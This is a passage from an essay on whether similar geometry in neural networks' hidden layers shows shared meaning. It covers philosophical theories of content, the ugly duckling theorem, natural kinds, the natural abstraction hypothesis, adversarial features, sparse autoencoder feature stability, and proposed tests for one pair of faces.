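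Townsend's own networks are close to a real case of this mistake. Townsend did not compare prototypes between lightness and saturation networks, but such a comparison is possible. Leaving out the darkest of the eight lightness levels and pairing the other seven in order with the seven saturation levels gives a correlation of 0.99 between the distances on Munsell's two scales.

For the larger set of chips, the learned prototypes match Munsell's scale at 0.97 for both properties. If we treat correlations as angles again, a lightness network is about 14° from its scale, the two scales are about 9° apart, and a saturation network is about 14° from its own scale. The two networks can therefore be at most about 37° apart, which means that their prototype distances must correlate at roughly 0.8 or more. (The figure is approximate because the 0.97s are averages over many networks, and the one for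 lightness covers all eight levels.)

That is about as high as the agreement between Townsend's large CAFE networks, which all had the same task, and far above the 0.37 that lightness and saturation networks reached on individual chips. The all-points comparison shows the difference between the tasks because it pairs each chip with itself. The prototype comparison doesn't use common examples, so it lacks this check.

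### Causes, resemblance and training

Nicholas Shea's 2007 theory, as Townsend describes it, assigns content to clusters of points in the hidden layer. A cluster represents whichever category it is most strongly associated with, regardless of its distance from other clusters. Two networks can therefore share one cluster without sharing any others, or share all of them in a different arrangement.

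On this theory the lightness and loudness networks are easy to tell apart, because light activates the clusters in one and sound activates those in the other. The theory also implies that Townsend's small face networks represent the same people despite their unrelated rankings, which is a natural way to describe them. Shea's main argument for the theory is that clusters explain how a network handles new examples. A new photograph of a person falls into the cluster formed by earlier photographs of that person, and the output layer then treats it the same way.

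O'Brien and Opie, by contrast, hold that the arrangement matters because it resembles the thing represented. They compare it to a map, on which distances between points correspond to distances between cities. The resemblance need not involve a shared physical property. On a weather map, the spacing of the lines corresponds to how steeply air pressure changes, although the lines themselves have no air pressure. Similarly, distances between a network's activation points can correspond to similarities and differences among colours or faces.

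The standard is loose. O'Brien and Opie require only that some of the objects and relations in one system correspond to some in the other, though they allow for stricter versions. But even the strictest, a perfect one-to-one correspondence, does not distinguish lightness from loudness. The line of seven prototypes in the lightness network resembles seven evenly spaced grades of loudness, or seven evenly spaced temperatures, exactly as well as it resembles seven grades of lightness.

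Something other than resemblance must therefore determine a network's subject. O'Brien and Opie speak of resemblance to the domain on which the network was trained, so on their account training makes one network about lightness and the other about loudness. Resemblance still determines how well each network represents its subject. If a lightness network placed grade 3 next to grade 6 but still named every grade correctly, O'Brien and Opie could say that it misrepresents how the grades are related. Shea's 2007 theory does not allow for such an error.

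Townsend argues that the colour networks support O'Brien and Opie, because their prototypes came to match the Munsell system although nobody trained them on the distances between categories. The match is good evidence that the networks' structure mirrors their subject, but weaker evidence about what determines their content, since Shea could accept all the measurements and still treat the structure as a by-product of learning.

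Churchland, too, accepted that causal connections with the environment partly fix content, which would let him distinguish light from sound. Fodor and Lepore thought this concession defeated his theory. If a causal connection to red things is enough to make an axis stand for redness, a causal connection to dogs should be enough to make a state stand for dogs, and the state's position becomes unnecessary. One could reply that causal connections fix the general subject, while position determines the finer differences within it. That view is coherent, but it implies that matching geometries alone can't show that two networks mean the same thing.

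What causes a representation does not always determine its meaning either. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since the two always appear together. Calvo Garzón applied this to networks in a thought experiment. One network learns sentences such as "There is a white rabbit", and the other learns sentences such as "There is a white 99% undetached rabbit part". Sentences about cats and everything else are changed in the same way, so "white" has the same relations to the other terms in both networks. He predicted that the two networks' geometries would match, and that the geometry of a third network, trained on the unknown language, would match both equally well.

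According to Calvo Garzón, Churchland responded that the second network would have to master fractions, parts and wholes, which would add bends to its paths through activation space. Calvo Garzón answered that ordinary English also contains those words, so a network trained on all of English would have the same bends. He had not trained any of these networks, so his prediction could be wrong. But if the geometries did match, the causes of each state would not settle whether it meant "rabbit" or "99% of a rabbit", because any input that shows a network a rabbit also shows it 99% of one.

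### The same problem in large models

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply this debate to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on one model of reality. They accept that models may come to organise their inputs in similar ways, but argue that this does not establish what the models represent, and so cannot show that the models have captured the structure of reality. Their objection does not apply to the more modest claim that models converge on similar statistics of their data.

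Suppose that dogs normally activate a certain state in a model, but a horse in poor light sometimes activates it too. We want to say that the model has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state represents whatever activates it, its content is "dog or horse in poor light", and the model made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Comparing the model with a second one does not solve this problem, because the second model may respond to the same horse in the same way.

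As a remedy, Landau and Keren favour looking at what a state is for. On older theories of this kind, a state represents dogs if it evolved to help an animal respond to dogs. Language models did not evolve, but Shea's later work, from 2018, allows purposes to arise from learning and successful use. A state could then be about dogs because responding correctly to dogs stabilised it during training, and the horse would count as an error. Landau and Keren therefore recommend tracing which later parts of a model use a state and for what task. This would also reveal the swapped output connections in the network for cats, dogs and lorries, which the correlation of distances did not reveal.

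They are less convincing when they take the results of Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. The correction accounts for apparent agreement that is due to chance, but the disjunction problem remains even when agreement is perfect. The lightness and loudness networks, for example, would pass any test for chance.

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, still argue that structural similarity can be the basis of content, but they agree that representational similarity analysis alone cannot show that a system represents anything. To represent something, the system must also pick out a target, identify some of the target's characteristics and evaluate the information it has, for instance by checking one source against another.

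By this standard, Townsend's classifiers are closer to the typewriter, because once trained they pass activations forward without checking anything. A model that takes in both pictures and text might do better, if it can detect that a caption contradicts its picture and correct itself. To find out, researchers would have to give it conflicting captions and pictures and see how it responds.

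## When a learned grouping is a meaningful category

In the network that Townsend examined, the seventh and tenth people have the closest prototypes. Suppose someone finds the same two people close together in all the other large CAFE networks, looks at their photographs and notices that both have a narrow jaw. This would show that the two people are close together in every network, but not that the networks have learned a category of narrow-jawed faces. The viewer came up with that description, and could probably have found something in common between any two faces.

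Suppose a viewer can notice thirty traits, and a third of people have each one, independently of the others. Two people picked at random both have a given trait with probability 1/9, so they share at least one trait with probability 1 − (8/9)³⁰, or about 97%. Real traits are not independent, so the exact figure means little. Still, a shared trait found after seeing the pair is very weak evidence about why the networks placed the two people together.

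The report about narrow-jawed faces combines four claims, each of which can be true without the others:

1. The grouping recurs when someone trains the network again.
2. The grouping predicts further properties of its members.
3. The network uses the grouping to produce its answers.
4. People have a concept for it.

A correlation of distances is evidence for the first claim only. A category is meaningful in the sense used here if the second claim holds, meaning that the category supports correct inferences about properties that played no part in forming it. Such a category doesn't have to match a human concept. Before 1900 nobody had the concept of a blood group, but blood groups already affected which transfusions were fatal. Almost everyone knows the star signs, but they predict very little.

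### Why closeness alone says so little

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar is almost uninformative unless we specify in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may compare the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Which two bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A network's distances reflect similarity in some respect or mixture of respects, which training helps determine, as the hue and lightness networks showed, but we can't identify those respects from the distances alone.

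Counting all the properties that two things share does not avoid the need to choose a respect in which to compare them. Satosi Watanabe proved this in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), and the result is known as the ugly duckling theorem. For example, we can compare three birds: a white swan with a ring on its leg, a white swan without a ring, and a duckling that is neither white nor ringed. If we treat two predicates as the same when they are true of the same birds, there are exactly eight predicates.

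| Predicate | First swan | Second swan | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and not white | no | no | no |
| Ringed | yes | no | no |
| White and not ringed | no | yes | no |
| Not white | no | no | yes |
| White | yes | yes | no |
| Ringed or not white | yes | no | yes |
| Not ringed | no | yes | yes |
| White or not white | yes | yes | yes |

Any two of the birds have the same answer in four rows, and in two of those rows the answer is "yes" for both. By this count, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other.

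The same happens with any number of objects. For n objects there are 2ⁿ predicates, one for each set of objects that a predicate could be true of. A predicate that is true of two particular objects can be true or false of each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. The ten people in the CAFE photographs have 1,024 predicates. The seventh and tenth people share 256 of them, and so do the first and eighth, whose prototypes were the farthest apart.

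Which predicates look simple depends on the vocabulary, so looking complex is not enough reason to exclude "ringed or not white". A language could have the words "ringed" and "blick", which means "ringed or not white", but no word for "white". Its speakers would have to describe the white birds among these three as "ringed or not blick". Even if we count only "white" and "ringed", the second swan matches the first swan in being white and the duckling in having no ring, so we still have to decide which property matters more.

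The theorem implies that any ranking by similarity must give some properties more weight than others. It doesn't imply that all groupings are equally good. Trained networks and people both weight properties in this way, so the useful question is whether a particular weighting leads to correct predictions.

### Kinds, clusters and prediction

Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) gives a reason for some confidence in human groupings. Learning from experience requires a sense of similarity, because we expect the next case to resemble earlier ones in some respects and not others. We must be born with part of that sense, and natural selection helps explain why it works, since animals that grouped things badly made bad predictions and tended to die young. But Quine also thought that science gradually replaces our first groupings with better ones. Colour, for example, is prominent in our sense of similarity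 but has little importance in physics.

The argument supports a grouping only for the purposes that shaped it. Evolution tested human groupings on many tasks, including finding food and avoiding predators. Training tested the face networks on naming ten people in one set of photographs, so their groupings have a record of success at that task, but not at predicting anyone's age or ancestry.

The philosopher Richard Boyd described a natural kind as a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, though no single property has to be present in every member. This explains why some groupings support many predictions. Members of a species resemble one another because of common descent and interbreeding, among other causes, so we can learn about one robin's anatomy by studying another. Carl Craver objected in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that people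 partly decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, so their interests affect which groupings count as kinds.

Boyd's account suggests looking for what causes the two faces to be neighbours. If the seventh and tenth people were siblings, shared genes would make their faces alike in many ways, including ways that the photographs don't show. A lamp in the same position would also make their pictures alike in many ways, but a grouping based on lighting would support predictions about the photographs, not the people.

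Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Neural Categories* (2008) uses invented factory objects to describe how a category supports prediction. Typical "bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Typical "rubes" are red, smooth cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, each typical property is present in 95% of its own kind and 5% of the other, and the properties are independent within each kind. If we see only that an object is blue, the probability that it contains vanadium is 90.5%. If it is also egg-shaped, the probability rises to 94.8%. If we know that the object is a blegg, the probability is 95%, whatever its colour and shape.

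The category thus sums up everything that one property reveals about another. A network with one central unit for the category needs only one connection per property, far fewer than it would need to connect every property to every other. But the category can hide exceptions. If sea-blue bleggs never glowed, a worker who found them scattered among a hundred others would probably not notice.

A reader's comment on the essay adds that clusters like this usually point to common causes, such as two geological processes, which is close to Boyd's view. Another comment points out that some relations don't form clusters. The makes, colours and dents of cars are related, and people have a feel for which combinations are unusual, but there is no set of categories behind them. The same may be true of faces, where the distance between two people's prototypes could be informative even if those people do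 not belong to any category smaller than "people".

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expects many different learners to arrive at the same categories. He argues that most details of a system are lost in noise before they can affect anything far away, so a short summary is enough for most predictions at a distance. For a gas in a box, that summary might be the energy, the volume and the number of particles. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds will learn such summaries, and that most ordinary human concepts are summaries of this kind.

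Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a limited version. Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to them. Each explains the relation between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, which may be quite different for the two learners. Alice's variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
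- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

If Λ is natural, Alice can work it out from any variable of Bob's that meets the first condition. Bob's variable must contain all the information common to X₁ and X₂, because otherwise X₁ would still provide information about X₂ once his variable was known. That common information includes Λ, since Λ can be worked out from either observation. The converse also holds, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice is guaranteed to be able to work out Λ only if she can do so from each of them alone. Wentworth and Lorell show that small violations of the conditions weaken the guarantee only slightly.

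Two photographs of one person illustrate the theorem. If a photographer takes them on different days, in different lighting, the lasting features of the face are approximately natural, because either picture reveals them and they explain what the pictures have in common. If both pictures come from one sitting, they also share the lighting, so the natural variable is the face together with the lighting. The difference illustrates an objection in *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research, that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Wentworth replied that the division of the world into separate places and times gives a strongly preferred choice. In this example, that would favour comparing pictures from different days, but a network receives whichever pictures its trainer chose.

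The theorem also doesn't cover similarity rankings. It guarantees that one learner's variable determines the other's, but not that the distances between values are similar for both learners. Two networks could both have natural categories for the ten people and still disagree completely about who resembles whom. Townsend's small face networks did almost exactly that. Natural variables also don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined with certainty from either observation and that accounts for all of the dependence between the two.

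*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a more basic objection, that learners share categories mainly because they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. It describes a game in which two players see the same six-by-six grid of black and white pixels and have the same memory limits. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, so it needs the categories "top" and "bottom". The other scores for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle, so it needs "edge" and "middle".

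In a reply to the essay, a defender of the hypothesis accepted that learners with narrow abilities may use different subsets of the natural categories. But the defender argued that a learner with general abilities should need nearly all of them, and that the hypothesis would be false if capable learners with different goals failed to converge. Agreement among the face networks cannot test this, because those networks had the same goal and learned from the same photographs. Even large models that differ in design learn mostly from pictures and text that people chose to make, which may explain some of their agreement.

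### Regularities that people cannot see

Networks can share a regularity that predicts correctly but means nothing to people. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They started with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and altered each picture very slightly until the network classified, for example, a dog as a cat. They then labelled the altered picture "cat", although people still saw a dog, and trained a new network on thousands of such pictures.

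To a person, the new training set looked wrongly labelled. Yet the new network named about 63% of unaltered test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every picture of one category received the label of the next, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached about 44%. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that go with the assigned categories in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features, because small changes to a picture can reverse them. They also found that networks of different designs learned similar ones.

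Here the first three claims hold and the fourth seems to fail, but later work has qualified both halves of that conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues reported that non-robust features were much less useful to networks that learned without labels, so these features may be a product of one way of training rather than a property of cats. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues asked people questions such as which of two slightly altered pictures looked more like a cat. The answers matched the alterations more often than expected by chance, so people may be faintly sensitive to some of these patterns without having any concept for them.

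### Do extracted features recur?

Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for categories inside large models. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to express each of a trained model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and name it after the inputs that activate it.

If the features were properties of the model, retraining the autoencoder from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it often doesn't. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. These comparisons retrain the autoencoder but leave the model unchanged, so they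 test the autoencoder and don't measure whether two models share features.

Later figures vary widely with the settings. *Position* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features with suitable design choices, and finds that consistent features tended to receive similar explanations. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match when the dictionary held 512 features, but only 54.5% did when it held 32,768 and more features could be active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders at each setting. About 64% of features recurred in all three when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary recurred most, although the researchers had expected isolated features to do so.

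*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, compared 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Removing the recurring features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many of the others. As a group, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each run divided that region along different directions.

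A good explanation turned out to be a poor sign that a feature would recur across training runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, but automatic methods could still find explanations that scored well, meaning that they predicted which texts activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, but its closest counterpart in the second run was almost unrelated to it. Such citations are a real regularity in legal text, so failing to recur does not make a feature meaningless, but it does count against treating one dictionary as the list of the model's concepts. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, make the same point more formally, arguing that a method that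 gives different answers on each run cannot be reliably recovering one true set.

Most of these studies count two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46°. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched features also have similar effects on a model's output. Li removed a feature from an image model's activations, separately removed the matching feature learned in another run, and compared the effects. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

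A cosine of 0.7 would rarely be enough to pass. Even if both features are active on exactly the same parts of an image, their contributions to the activations must differ by at least √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.71, times the size of the first contribution. Li found that this comparison, made where the features enter the model, predicted the final outcome for nearly all pairs. Two features can therefore be called "the same" even though their effects are very different. Li also wanted to test whether matched features keep the same name, but the available labels covered too few of them.

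### Testing one pair of faces

Nobody has run such tests on the seventh and tenth people, but most would take little effort. The first step is to check how often they are the closest pair in the other nineteen large networks. There are 45 possible pairs, so if the networks' rankings were unrelated, this pair would come first in three or more networks less than 1% of the time. Three out of nineteen would be more than chance predicts, but too small a minority to justify writing that "the networks" group these two people.

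Someone could retrain the networks on new photographs, as suggested earlier, and then change the task. Training networks to reproduce the faces instead of naming them would test whether the grouping depends on naming. Replacing the other eight people would also help, because a network that has to tell a different set of people apart may give different features more weight.

Testing whether the grouping is predictive requires properties that had no part in training, such as jaw width measured from other photographs, age, or family relationship. The researcher should choose them in advance. If distances on a property are unrelated to distances in the network, this pair has a 1 in 45 chance of also being the closest on that property. With ten such properties, the chance that it is the closest on at least one is about 20%. A better test uses all 45 pairs and checks whether people who are close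 in the networks tend to be close on the property. Photographs of people the network never learned to name would provide a further test. If the network has a category of narrow-jawed faces, it should place new people with narrow jaws near the seventh and tenth.

Interventions can test what the network uses. One could remove from the hidden activations the direction from the average of all ten prototypes to the midpoint between these two. If the network relies on what the two people share, it should then confuse them more often with the other eight, but still tell them apart from each other. Removing the direction from one of the two prototypes to the other should have the opposite effect. Removing random directions of similar size is a necessary control, since any damage to the activations may cause errors. To test the jaw itself, one could widen both jaws in the photographs with editing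 software. If the prototypes stay as close as before, the jaw was probably not the reason they were close.

Blind naming would test whether people have a concept for the grouping. One group sees several pairs, including this one and the distant first and eighth people, and writes down what each pair has in common without knowing how the networks placed them. A second group reads each description and picks the two people out of ten who fit it best. Guessing would be right once in 45 times. If the second group identifies the distant pair just as often, the success of "narrow jaw" shows only that people are good at describing faces. The same comparison with the closest pair in an untrained network would guard against the problem that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

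| Outcome for the seventh and tenth people | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Close in only a few networks | Mostly an accident of single runs |
| Close in most networks, but not with new photographs | Probably an effect of lighting or another feature of the original pictures |
| Close with new photographs, but closeness predicts nothing else | A stable grouping with no known use beyond the task |
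| Closeness predicts other properties, but removing the shared direction changes nothing | The layer contains the information, but the network may not need it to name people |
| Closeness predicts other properties and the network uses it, but people cannot name it | A meaningful category without a human concept |
| People agree on a name, but closeness predicts nothing else | A description of how the faces look, not a discovery about the people |
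| All the tests succeed, including the one with strangers | Good evidence for a meaningful category that people can also recognise |

A failed intervention is less conclusive than the table suggests, because the network may hold the same information in several directions, and removing one leaves the others. How much a failure to predict shows also depends on which properties the researcher measured. If the two people turned out to be cousins, a researcher who had measured only jaws and ages could easily have missed it.
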